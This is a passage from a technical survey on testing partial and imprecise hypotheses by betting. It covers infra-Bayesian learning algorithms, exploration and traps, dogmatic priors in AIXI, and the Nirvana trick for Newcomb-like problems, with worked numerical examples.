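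The pessimistic bettor corrects forecasts that are too high but still agree with a true model. In the earlier example, where the reward is always 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 agrees with a true model that sets a minimum of 0.7, so the model's bettor has no reason to bet. In a game of 1,000 rounds, ε is about 0.026, and the pessimist's wealth grows by about 0.26% per round from this error, enough to double in about 264 rounds. But the pessimist started with almost half of all the wealth, so its wealth can't grow to much more than double, and the market must soon lower its forecast. Appel and Kosoy prove that, for any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the forecasts overstate the total expected reward over *T* rounds by at most √*T*(2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))). With δ = 0.01, this is about 0.15 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.015 per round over 100,000.

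### The removal rule

Appel and Kosoy's decision algorithm uses these forecasts to choose actions. It also keeps a running total for each model. On each round, it adds the squared distance between the forecast and the model, averaged over the actions it might take. It removes a model once the total exceeds ln(2*N*/δ). It removes any given true model with probability at most δ.

The proof of this bound can be restated as a bet by Sceptic against the model. On a round where the market multiplies the wealth of the model's bettor by *b* and the squared distance is *d*, the bet multiplies Sceptic's capital by 1/(*b*(1 − *d*)). In the round above, this factor is 1.22 if the outcome is 1 and 0.82 if it is 0. If A is true, the factor's expected value is at most 0.4 × 1.22 + 0.6 × 0.82 ≈ 0.98, which is below 1, so the factor is an e-variable for A. The rest of the argument has four steps.

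1. The model's bettor starts with 1/(2*N*) and can never own more than 1 unit, so the product of all the factors *b* is at most 2*N*.
2. Each factor 1/(1 − *d*) is at least e^*d*, so their product is at least e raised to the total distance.
3. Sceptic's capital is therefore at least e raised to the total distance, divided by 2*N*.
4. If the total exceeds ln(2*N*/δ), Sceptic's capital exceeds 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, this happens with probability at most δ if the model is true.

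The algorithm applies Cournot's principle. The designer fixes *N*, δ and the betting rules before the first round, so the total exceeding ln(2*N*/δ) is a test event. Its probability is at most δ in every environment consistent with the model. When it happens, the algorithm acts as if the model were false, although the model may be true and the event due to chance.

The designer of a learning algorithm can calculate the loss that a choice of threshold risks. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound includes a term 2*T*δ for the rounds a learner may lose after an unlucky failure. With 100 models, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this term is 200 units of reward. Lowering δ to 0.001 reduces it to 20 and raises the removal threshold only from 9.9 to 12.2. The designer can therefore weigh the loss from rejecting a true model against the loss from rejecting false models more slowly, whereas Borel had to set his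 levels by convention.

The rule is slower than a direct bet. With 100 models and δ = 0.01, the threshold is ln(20,000) ≈ 9.9. If the forecasts stayed at 0.6, A's total would grow by 0.020 per round, and A would leave the list after about 490 rounds. A Sceptic who bet directly on a chance of 0.6, and was right, would typically turn 1 unit into 20,000 in about 122 rounds. The rule is slower because the squared distance, 0.020, is only about a quarter of the relative entropy, 0.081, which sets the growth rate of the direct bet. If the aim is only to reject a true A at most 1% of the time, the Sceptic needs a capital of just 100, which typically takes about 57 rounds. However, the Sceptic has to choose the rival 0.6 beforehand, whereas the market supplies a rival for every model on every round.

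The rule also does not guarantee that every false model will be discarded. If a source produces a 1 only in every fifth round, a Sceptic who expects the pattern can refute A. But each model in this market permits the same distributions on every round, so no bettor can represent the pattern. The forecasts can stay below 0.4, where their distance from A is zero, and in that case A remains on the list.

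Even before removal, a model loses influence as the forecasts move away from it. On each round, the algorithm chooses probabilities for its actions to limit the gap between the values of the remaining models and the reward it forecasts. A model has full weight if its squared distance from the forecast is within an allowance of ln(2*N*/δ)/*T*, and proportionally less beyond that. Over 1,000 rounds the allowance is 0.0099, so A would have about half its full weight when the forecast is 0.6. Reducing the weight of distant models makes sense because actions that reveal a large distance between forecast and model also help the learner test the model.

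A bettor cannot start with 1/(2*N*) when the list of models is infinite, so Appel and Kosoy choose a finite number of representative models such that every model on the list is within a small Hellinger distance of one of them. They then enlarge each representative to include every distribution within that distance. If a model on the list is true, its enlarged representative contains it and is also true. If the hypotheses were complete, the representative nearest to a true hypothesis would usually be false.

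### Confidence sets and outright contradiction

An earlier approach compares models with observed averages rather than with a market's forecasts. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a learner who repeatedly chooses among "arms", like those of slot machines, each with a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes. Kosoy's algorithm is an upper confidence bound method. In the ordinary linear version of such methods, the learner keeps a confidence set of models that fit the data well enough, and chooses the arm that looks best under the most favourable of them. Either that model is right and the learner has chosen well, or the rewards will differ from its predictions and the confidence set will shrink.

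In the simplest case, the learner calculates an optimistic estimate for each arm by adding 2√(ln *T*/*n*) to the arm's average reward over *n* tries. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the game lasts *T* = 10,000 rounds. An arm that averages 0.2 has an estimate of about 0.50 after 400 tries and 0.32 after 2,500. The learner abandons the arm once its estimate falls below another arm's.

A learner can also use averages to test credal sets. If a model requires the expected outcome to lie in some convex set on every round, the average of *n* outcomes should be within roughly 1/√*n* of that set, however nature varies its choices. The learner can therefore remove models whose sets are too far from the average. This applies Cournot's principle again, with a large deviation as the test event. In the linear version of the problem, Kosoy's regret bound grew with the square of the dimension of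 the hypothesis class, and Appel and Kosoy reduced this to growth in proportion to the dimension.

A single observation can eliminate a hypothesis that lists only what is possible, without probabilities. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) uses hypotheses of this kind. Each one assigns every situation a set of permitted labels, and it is compatible with a record only if every label in the record was permitted. One of the paper's examples is the syntax of a programming language. If a Python file begins with "2=", the next symbol must be another "=", but many symbols can follow "2==". Hypothesis B fits this format because it permits either value for the first bit of a pair and only one value for the second. Hypothesis A can't be expressed this way, because it permits both values on every round and differs from the trivial hypothesis only in its probabilities.

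This rule needs no threshold and never eliminates a true hypothesis, but one wrongly recorded bit would permanently eliminate B. Kosoy mentions that adding noise to the hypotheses could allow for rare exceptions, but leaves this out for simplicity.

Elimination by contradiction can also be slow. The learner predicts a set of labels and makes a mistake if the set omits the actual label or includes one that the true hypothesis forbids. Suppose there are 100 situations and 100 hypotheses. Each hypothesis requires the label 1 in its own situation and permits both 0 and 1 in all the others. If the learner predicts only 1 and sees a 0, it eliminates just one hypothesis. If it instead keeps predicting "0 or 1" in the situation where the true hypothesis requires 1, every prediction is a mistake, but the learner cannot tell this from the labels. By Kosoy's results, an adversary can force 99 mistakes.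 If each of the 100 hypotheses instead gave a single label in every situation, the learner could make at most 6 mistakes by predicting the label that most of the remaining hypotheses give, because each mistake would eliminate at least half of them.

More generally, Kosoy proves that, depending on the hypothesis class, the number of mistakes over *T* rounds must either stay within a fixed limit, grow like √*T* up to logarithmic factors, or grow in proportion to *T*.

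### Reweighting without removal

The original infra-Bayesian update, from 2020, has no threshold for removing anything. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives the formula for sets whose members each have a probability distribution, a scale and an offset. A plan's value under a member is the scale times the plan's expected reward, plus the offset. After an observation, the agent multiplies each member's scale by the probability its distribution gave the observation, and adds to its offset the reward expected from the possibilities now ruled out. Finally, the agent rescales all the values together so that a plan that always earns 0 has value 0 and one that always earns 1 has value 1.

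In this example, two distributions, *P* and *Q*, generate the set. A lamp lights up with probability 0.8 under *P* and 0.1 under *Q*. If it stays dark, the agent receives 0.5. If it lights up, the agent chooses between a safe action, which earns 0.3, and a risky one, which earns 0.4 under *P* and nothing under *Q*. When the lamp lights up, the offset is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for *P* and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for *Q*. The table gives the values before the final rescaling, which does not change their order.

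| Action | Value under *P* | Value under *Q* | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.34 | 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Risky | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.42 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.42 |

The agent takes the risky action, as it would have planned before the lamp lit up. If it had only conditioned each distribution on the observation, it would have switched to the safe action, because the worst cases would have been 0.3 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one. *Q* predicted the lamp badly and now matters less, because the agent's actions can move *Q*'s value only between 0.45 and 0.55. But the agent does not discard *Q*. Even if *Q* had given the observation a probability of zero, its offset would have remained as a constant.

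This update aims to keep an agent's later choices consistent with its plan, not to decide whether *Q* is false. The weight of *Q* in the decision depends on rewards in a branch that never happened, and Dawid's prequential principle excludes such dependence from a betting test. If the dark lamp had given no reward, both offsets would be zero, and the worst cases would be 0.03 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one. The agent would then choose the safe action after the same observation.

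### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements this update in an agent for small problems whose state does not change. As a check, the paper gives the agent a single member with an ordinary prior and compares it with a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. The two agents behaved identically when run with the same random numbers.

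In another experiment, the chance of a reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second. An unknown mechanism chooses both chances anew on every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees a chance of at least 0.4. Its expected reward can fall short of the better arm's by at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, whereas an agent who always picks the first arm can fall short by up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. The experimenters acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, so the result is weak evidence of an advantage over Bayesian agents in general. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn anything here either, and it would stay with the second arm even if the first kept paying more.

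The most informative experiment has two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and one that does so with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm is also a trap that sometimes causes a loss of 1,000 units. The reported regrets fit a design with 100 rounds per run and a 1% chance of this loss on each pull of the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which arm is better but none over whether the world is risky. Of the two Bayesian agents, the "greedy" one always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and the other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts on it.

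| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
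| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a greedy Bayesian with an accurate prior and does far better than one whose prior is badly wrong. In the mostly safe worlds, however, its median regret is 39.6 out of a possible 40, because its caution leads it to pull the worse arm on almost every round. The safe and risky hypotheses make the same predictions about that arm, so pulling it can't refute either one, and the agent never discovers that the world is safe.

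The experimenters limit their claims to finite outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and they concede that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### The cost of computation

Appel and Kosoy's guarantees limit how much data a learner needs but not how long it must compute. The estimator uses a separate bettor for every model, and the number of models can grow exponentially with the length of their descriptions. For episodes in which an agent moves between states, their regret bound grows like √*T*, compared with *T*^(2/3) in earlier work. They do not know whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the √*T* rate.

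Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for one class of problems. In these problems, the arms are points in one ball, the outcomes are points in another, and the reward is a linear function of both. Under each hypothesis, the expected outcome satisfies linear equations that depend on the arm. A further condition excludes equations whose solutions barely touch the ball of outcomes.

Their learner starts with a guess that permits too few outcomes and weakens it when observations fall outside, rather than starting with a long list of models and removing the false ones. The guess is an ellipsoid of combinations of arm and expected outcome. In the simpler version, the learner plays one arm for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Because the guess is too narrow, its worst-case values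 are too optimistic, and the learner tries the arms where this optimism is greatest.

The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of *n*, because each one increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor. A block of *n* rounds may add up to about *n* units of regret if it leads to an enlargement, and about √*n* otherwise. The best block length for *T* rounds is about *T*^(2/3), and the regret grows at the same rate. A second version ends a block as soon as the average is far enough outside, given the number of rounds so far, and its regret grows as √*T*. Over a million rounds, the first version's regret is about 10,000 units and the second's is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, a language model that worked from their notes.

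Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. Others are to let the arms form a general polytope, or to let the equations depend on the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis in a more complicated way. In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the hypothesis is known, so the difficulty does not come from having to discard false hypotheses. But Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which learning is computationally hard even though finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known.

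## Hypotheses about environments that respond to the agent

A learner that chooses its own actions also chooses which parts of a hypothesis it tests. For the betting protocol to cover such a learner, the partial hypothesis must give a set of permitted distributions for each history and action. Each round then has four steps.

1. The agent chooses an action, which may depend on the history, on a coin toss or on Sceptic's capital.
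2. The hypothesis supplies the permitted set for that history and action.
3. Sceptic chooses a non-negative payoff whose upper expectation over this set is at most 1.
4. The observation arrives, and Sceptic multiplies the capital by the payoff for that observation.

### Validity under every policy

If the hypothesis is true, Sceptic's capital reaches *c* with probability at most 1/*c* under every policy, even one designed to help Sceptic.

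1. Suppose Sceptic has a capital of *K* after some history, and the agent then takes action *a*.
2. The real distribution of the next observation belongs to the permitted set for that history and action. The payoff's expected value is therefore at most 1, and the expected capital after the round is at most *K*.
3. This is true of every action, so it is also true of any average over actions, whatever probabilities the policy gives them.
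4. The capital is therefore a test supermartingale under the real environment and the agent's policy, and Ville's inequality gives the bound.

The agent can decide which bets Sceptic gets to make, but none of them is favourable to Sceptic if the hypothesis is true.

Other statistics are easier to manipulate. Suppose a room has many levers, each with a 0.4 chance of paying on every pull. An agent wants to discredit the true claim that no lever's chance exceeds 0.4, so it pulls each lever until it pays and then moves to the next. A lever that took *n* pulls has a success rate of 1/*n*, and the average of these rates over many levers is about 0.61. An analyst who treated that average as an estimate of the levers' chances would reject the claim. Sceptic gains nothing from the trick, because a bet that multiplies the capital by 1.5 when the lever pays and by 2/3 when it doesn't still has an expected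 factor of 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1 on every pull.

The proof assumes that the agent cannot foresee the observation. If the agent could see the mechanism and pull a lever only when it was about to pay, every pull would succeed, and Sceptic would soon refute a true claim.

### Claims about actions that the agent never takes

The guarantee limits wrongful refutations, but it doesn't help Sceptic detect false hypotheses. Suppose there are two levers, A and B. A always gives a reward of 0.8 units. The hypothesis doesn't restrict A's reward, but it implies that B's expected reward is at least 0.7 units on every pull, whatever came before. In fact B gives 1 unit half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average is 0.5.

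If the agent always pulls A, Sceptic's capital can never rise. The hypothesis allows any result from A to be certain, so no payoff on A can exceed 1. The hypothesis is still false, because the consistency condition for a true model also covers actions that the agent never takes. No other test could detect this, because under this policy every record has the same probability as in an otherwise identical environment where B does average 0.7.

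Now suppose the agent sometimes pulls B. If Sceptic suspects the true chance of 0.5, the best bet multiplies the capital by 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 when B pays and by 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 when it does not. The growth rate is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

per pull of B, so the capital typically doubles every eight pulls and reaches 100 after about 53. The table gives the number of rounds in which the agent can expect to pull B that often.

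| How often the agent pulls B | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| Every round | 53 |
| One round in ten, on average | 530 |
| One round in a hundred, on average | 5,300 |
| With probability 1/√*n* on round *n* | 740 |
| With probability 1/*n* on round *n* | 5 × 10²² |
| Never | No number is enough |

The agent loses an average of 0.3 units each time it pulls B instead of A, so it loses about 16 units in refuting the hypothesis, whichever schedule it uses. Exploring less often delays the result without reducing this loss. If the agent explores with probability 1/*n*, it will pull B infinitely often in an endless game, but the answer may come too late to be useful.

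Exploration can also fail to expose a false hypothesis if its timing is predictable. If the agent pulls B on exactly every tenth round, B could average 0.7 on those rounds and pay nothing on all the others. The observed payoffs would then agree with a hypothesis that is false on most rounds. This can't happen if the agent decides each round by a private coin toss, because B's chances for the round may depend on the history but not on the toss.

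Random exploration still leaves some claims about long runs of the same action practically untested. Suppose a hypothesis implies that B pays a fortune after ten pulls in a row. An agent who pulls B at random on a tenth of the rounds would need about 11 billion rounds, on average, to produce one such run.

### Choosing actions for the evidence they give

If Sceptic controls the actions, the natural question is which ones make the capital grow fastest. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, study a hypothesis about several "arms", for example that a drug has no effect at any of several doses. On each round, nature draws one outcome for every arm, always from the same joint distribution. The statistician chooses an arm based on earlier results and sees only that arm's outcome. Sandoval et al. prove that the test is valid however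 the statistician chooses. They find that adaptive choice adds little difficulty to establishing validity, and that the main difficulty is achieving power.

In this setting the statistician also chooses how to divide the stake among a fixed menu of e-variables. The best growth rate for each arm is the largest expected logarithmic growth that any division of the stake can achieve on it. A test is log-optimal if, whenever at least one arm violates the hypothesis, its long-run growth rate is with probability one at least as high as that of any competing test that divides its stake over such a menu. The competitors include tests that use the past outcomes of every arm, and even one that is given the best arm and the best division from the start.

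The choice of lever affects how quickly Sceptic's capital grows. Suppose the hypothesis is that each lever pays at least 0.7 units on average, while in fact A pays 1 unit with probability 0.65 and B with probability 0.5. The best growth rates are 0.0058 for A and 0.087 for B. Sceptic typically needs about 800 rounds to reach a capital of 100 by pulling only A, 99 by alternating, and 53 by pulling only B.

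Sandoval and colleagues' main result is SPRUCE, an algorithm that is log-optimal without any prior information about the arms. After trying each arm once, it applies an upper confidence bound method to growth rates instead of rewards. For each arm, it takes the growth rate that the best fixed division would have achieved so far and adds an allowance for uncertainty. Sandoval and colleagues also prove that the average time to reach a capital of *c* is at least ln *c* divided by the best arm's growth rate. The ratio of SPRUCE's average time to this bound tends to 1 as *c* grows. In their simulations, SPRUCE approached the growth rate of a test that was given the best arm in advance, while taking the arms in turn or at random kept the growth rate close to zero.

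These results hold in the long run, and the allowance can be large at first. With ordinary settings for its two adjustable constants (γ = 2.1 and ζ = 1), the allowance for each lever after 500 pulls of each is about 1.0, more than ten times the difference between the two growth rates. The algorithm would still be dividing its pulls almost evenly, long after a Sceptic who alternated between the levers and knew the right bets had reached 100. The optimality also depends on each lever behaving the same way on every round. If the levers react to the agent, the one that gave the most evidence in earlier rounds may give none in later ones, although validity is unaffected.

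The arm that produces evidence fastest can be a poor source of reward. In the example, A gives more reward than B, so an agent seeking reward pulls A, where evidence against the hypothesis accumulates fifteen times more slowly.

The learner in Park and colleagues' work has to identify the best of several options, so it must not neglect any option that matters. Their stopping rule comes with a guarantee only if the capital against every wrong list of averages grows exponentially, with the same minimum rate for all lists more than a given distance from the truth. A learner who abandons an option after a few tries cannot meet this condition. If a wrong list differs from the true one only in that option's average, both lists give the same probability to everything the learner sees from then on, so the capital against the wrong list stops growing.

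### Irreversible actions

Some actions can be tried only once. If the machine locks forever after a single pull of B, Sceptic can make only one bet on B. The largest permitted payoff against the claim that B averages at least 0.7 is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so no result could refute the claim at level 10.

A single trial can refute a more extreme claim. If the hypothesis is that a mushroom kills with probability at least 0.99, Sceptic can multiply his capital by 100 when one person eats it and survives. But nobody who takes the hypothesis seriously will eat the mushroom. If the hypothesis is instead that the mushroom is harmless with probability at least 0.99, one death also multiplies the capital by 100. The agent who ran the test is then dead and cannot use the result, but other people may be able to if the hypothesis also covers them.

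Learning theorists call an action a trap if it permanently deprives the agent of reward it could otherwise have obtained. Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces traps alongside learnability because they can make learning impossible. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 on every later round, the other leads to a reward of 0, and the agent cannot go back. For any policy, the agent's expected loss is at least half of the available reward under at least one arrangement of the doors, because it cannot find out which door is which until it has gone through one.

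### Beliefs that prevent their own test

An agent may also avoid a harmless action because it wrongly believes the action is a trap. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example using AIXI, an idealized agent that chooses actions by their expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments, much as Solomonoff's predictor uses a mixture of sequences. The paper's "dogmatic prior" gives most of its weight to environments that behave normally while the agent follows a particular policy and give no reward forever once it deviates.

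For example, suppose an agent earns 0.1 units per round by doing nothing. If it acts, it would earn 1 unit per round under the ordinary hypothesis, but nothing ever again under the dogmatic hypothesis. If the dogmatic hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.999, acting has an expected reward of 0.001 units per round, so the agent does nothing. Both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the agent then observes, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 999 to 1 forever.

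Under the dogmatic hypothesis, the reward after any deviation is certain to be zero, so a single positive reward after a deviation would refute it. The agent never observes one because it believes the hypothesis and therefore never deviates.

Leike and Hutter prove that, for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a chosen small amount. This prior still gives positive weight to every computable environment. Positive weight on the truth is enough for a predictor that only observes, because its beliefs don't affect which observations it gets, as an agent's do.

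Optimistic errors tend to correct themselves, because an agent that overrates an action will take it and see the result. A learner can therefore earn high rewards with forecasts that, like those of Appel and Kosoy's estimator, are accurate only for the actions it chooses, as long as its errors about the other actions are optimistic. Optimism is the standard remedy for dogmatic pessimism in problems without traps, but it would be ruinous if the first deviation really were punished forever.

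A hypothesis that predicts disaster unless the agent does one particular thing can control an infra-Bayesian agent's behaviour, just as it controls AIXI's, if it has enough prior weight. The agent values a policy by taking the worst case within each hypothesis and averaging over hypotheses with prior weights, so this hypothesis lowers the value of policies that do anything else. A hypothesis that predicts disaster whatever the agent does has no effect on the choice, because it adds the same amount to every policy's value.

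### Environments that depend on the policy

The environments discussed so far react only to what the agent has done, but the one in Newcomb's problem reacts to what the agent would do. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Omega, who predicts the agent perfectly, has put the million in the opaque box only if the agent would take that box alone. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb represents such a problem as a rule that gives the distribution of the next observation for each policy and each sequence of earlier observations.

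In an ordinary environment, a record has the same probability under every deterministic policy that would have taken the recorded actions, so it tests a hypothesis's claims about all of those policies. If the environment depends on the policy itself, the record directly tests only the claims about the policy the agent followed.

Sceptic may not know the agent's policy. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. Suppose the coin lands tails and Omega pays nothing. This outright contradicts the hypothesis about Omega if the agent would have paid after heads. Sceptic can find that out by reading the agent's program, but not by seeing only the agent's actions, because the agent may be one that would have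 refused.

Even without knowing the agent's policy, Sceptic can run a valid test by playing many simultaneous games, one for each policy that the hypothesis distinguishes. Sceptic drops a game when the agent does something inconsistent with that game's policy, so the game for the real policy is never dropped. Sceptic then reports the smallest capital among the remaining games, but this means Sceptic can report a gain only when the record is surprising under every policy that fits the agent's actions.

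Repetition seems to make claims about other policies testable only if the agent sometimes acts as those policies would. Suppose the hypothesis is that, in each episode of Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction is right with probability at least 0.99, but Omega in fact always puts the million in the opaque box. An agent who always takes only that box will find the million every time and never test the claim about people who take both boxes. If the agent takes both boxes in one episode and the million is there, a Sceptic who staked everything on that result multiplies the capital by 100.

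But this test treats each episode as a fresh trial of a short policy. An Omega who can read the agent's program might base every prediction on the whole program, for example by filling the box in all episodes for anyone who takes both boxes less than half the time. The agent has only one program, so a thousand episodes are then a single trial of one long policy. To learn what happens to other programs, one has to observe other agents and assume that Omega applies the same rule to them. That assumption is part of the hypothesis, and one cannot test it using a single agent's history.

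### The Nirvana trick

Infra-Bayesian theorists want an agent to handle such problems using hypotheses in which the environment responds only to actions. They originally replaced the policy-dependent environment with a set of ordinary ones. Each has a different policy written into it and behaves as Omega would towards an agent with that policy. The agent doesn't know which of these environments it is in, so it plans for the worst case.

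This alone leads to bad choices, because the worst case includes environments in which Omega is wrong. The Nirvana trick excludes these environments by sending the agent to an imaginary state of maximal reward, called Nirvana, as soon as its action differs from the policy written into the environment. Under the formal rule in *Proofs Theorems 6 8 Propositions 2 3*, the agent then stays there whatever it does next. The table shows the effect in Newcomb's problem.

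| The agent takes | Omega recorded "one box" | Omega recorded "both boxes" | Worst case without Nirvana | Worst case with Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0, or Nirvana | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000, or Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Adding Nirvana makes the agent take one box instead of both. It expresses the assumption that Omega is never wrong in a theory whose agents consider only worst cases, and nobody expects it to occur. The original version works only with deterministic policies, because an agent that acts at random could reach Nirvana by luck. Any coin the agent uses therefore has to be part of the environment.

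Gelb's version replaces Nirvana with lost probability. When an action contradicts the recorded policy, that branch is treated as a logical contradiction and its probability is removed, so it adds nothing to expected loss. In counterfactual mugging, Gelb sets the loss at 0 for gaining $10,000, 1 for losing $100 and about 0.99 for no change. An agent who would pay has an expected loss of 0.5 if the recorded policy is to pay. If the recorded policy is to refuse, the heads branch disappears and the tails branch contributes 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The worst case is therefore 0.5 for an agent who pays and 0.99 for one who refuses, so the agent pays.

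### Pseudocausality

The Nirvana device works only if the agent's actions might contradict a wrong record of its policy. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large box only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. Suppose the agent would do so, but would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty. Nature can record that the agent takes both boxes in either case. Omega then leaves the large box empty, and the agent takes both. This matches the record, so the agent does not reach Nirvana, and its worst case is $1,000. An agent who always takes both boxes has the same worst case, so the model gives no reason to prefer the first policy, which earns $1 million in the real problem.

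The difficulty disappears if Omega instead leaves the large box empty only when the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. If an agent would take only the large box even when it is empty, then the appearance of an empty box immediately shows that the record is wrong.

Infra-Bayesian theorists call the restriction that separates these cases pseudocausality. In the original theory, a hypothesis is pseudocausal if one can state it as a set of possibilities for whole histories, including actions, without mentioning the policy. The policy matters only because it rules out histories in which it would have acted differently. *Proofs Theorems 6 8 Propositions 2 3* uses Nirvana to turn pseudocausal hypotheses into causal ones, which describe environments that react only to actions. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* explains that a condition of the same name connects good policies for Gelb's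 model with good policies for the original problem. Roughly, if nature can make the best policy do worse by recording a different one, there must be some chance that the agent's actions will contradict the record.

A little noise can satisfy this condition. Suppose that in the difficult transparent version, Omega mistakenly fills the large box in 1% of the cases where it should stay empty. Each false record then has a 1% chance of exposure. If nature uses false records in *m* of *n* episodes, the surviving probability is 0.99ᵐ. The average loss is (*m*/*n*) × 0.99ᵐ, where missing the million is a loss of 1 and getting it is a loss of 0. Over 1,000 episodes, this is largest when *m* is about 100, and it is then only 0.037. In a single episode it would be 0.99, so the agent needs repetition as well as noise.

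The reformulation also changes what can refute the hypothesis. Suppose that, in the difficult version without noise, an observer has read the agent's program and knows that the agent would take only the large box if it saw that the box was full, but the agent finds the box empty. This contradicts the claim that Omega predicts perfectly. It is not evidence against the infra-Bayesian model, which allows nature to record any policy consistent with the agent's actions. The model no longer includes a claim that only someone with access to the program could test, and that claim was the agent's reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

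## Where truth and refutation come apart

The infra-Bayesian truth condition compares a partial hypothesis with the distribution that generates the observations, whereas a betting test uses only the observations. Neither measures how much harm a false hypothesis does.

### True yet refuted

A long enough run of 1s refutes hypothesis A at any level, even if the chance of a 1 never exceeds 0.4, so that A is true. Ville's inequality limits the probability of this mistake to 1/*c* at level *c*, and Sceptic can reach that limit. Suppose the chance is exactly 0.4 and Sceptic stakes everything on 1 in every round. Five 1s in a row raise the capital to 2.5⁵, or about 98, and have probability 0.4⁵, or about 1 in 98. If the chance is 0.3, A is still true, but the probability of the same run is only about 1 in 412.

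A stricter level makes the mistake rarer but still possible, and it takes surprisingly little extra time. If the real chance is 0.6, a Sceptic who bets on 0.6 typically reaches 100 in 57 rounds and a million in 170. The mistake cannot happen with B, because only a mismatched pair can refute B.

The risk also accumulates across tests. If 100 laboratories independently test a true hypothesis, each with a 1% chance of wrongly refuting it at level 100, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Their average capital is safer evidence because it reaches 100 with probability at most 1%, since it equals what a single bettor would have after dividing one unit among the laboratories.

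### False yet never refuted

Suppose someone claims that a coin is fair on every toss, but the real chance of a 1 on toss *n* is 0.5 + 1/(*n* + 2), regardless of earlier results. The chance is 0.833 on the first toss, 0.75 on the second and about 0.501 on the thousandth. The claim is a complete hypothesis, and it is false on every toss.

A Sceptic who knows the real chances does best by multiplying the capital by 1 + 2/(*n* + 2) on a 1 and by 1 − 2/(*n* + 2) on a 0. The expected logarithm of this factor is roughly twice the squared deviation of the chance from 0.5. The squared deviations have a finite sum:

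1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 + … = π²/6 − 5/4 ≈ 0.395.

Over an endless game, the expected logarithm of the capital therefore grows only to about 0.82, which corresponds to a capital of 2.3. The table compares this coin with two others, whose chances of a 1 differ from 0.5 by 0.4/√*n* and by a constant 0.01. Sceptic knows the real chances in each case.

| Tosses | Typical capital, deviation 1/(*n* + 2) | Deviation 0.4/√*n* | Deviation 0.01 |
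|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 25 | 7.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3 | 108 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

For the 0.4/√*n* coin, the squared deviations are 0.16/*n*, and their sum grows without limit, about as fast as 0.16 ln *n*. In a million tosses, these deviations add about 800 extra 1s on average, while chance alone typically shifts the count by about 500. The deviations of 1/(*n* + 2) add only about 13.

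In 1948 Shizuo Kakutani proved a general theorem about products of independent distributions, which determines when two such coins can be distinguished from an infinite record of tosses. *A Phase Transition in Random Coin Tossing* states one half of the theorem for coins. If the squared deviations have an infinite sum, the real distribution and the fair-coin distribution are mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability one under the real distribution and zero under the fair coin. By Ville's theorem, some Sceptic then becomes infinitely rich with probability one.

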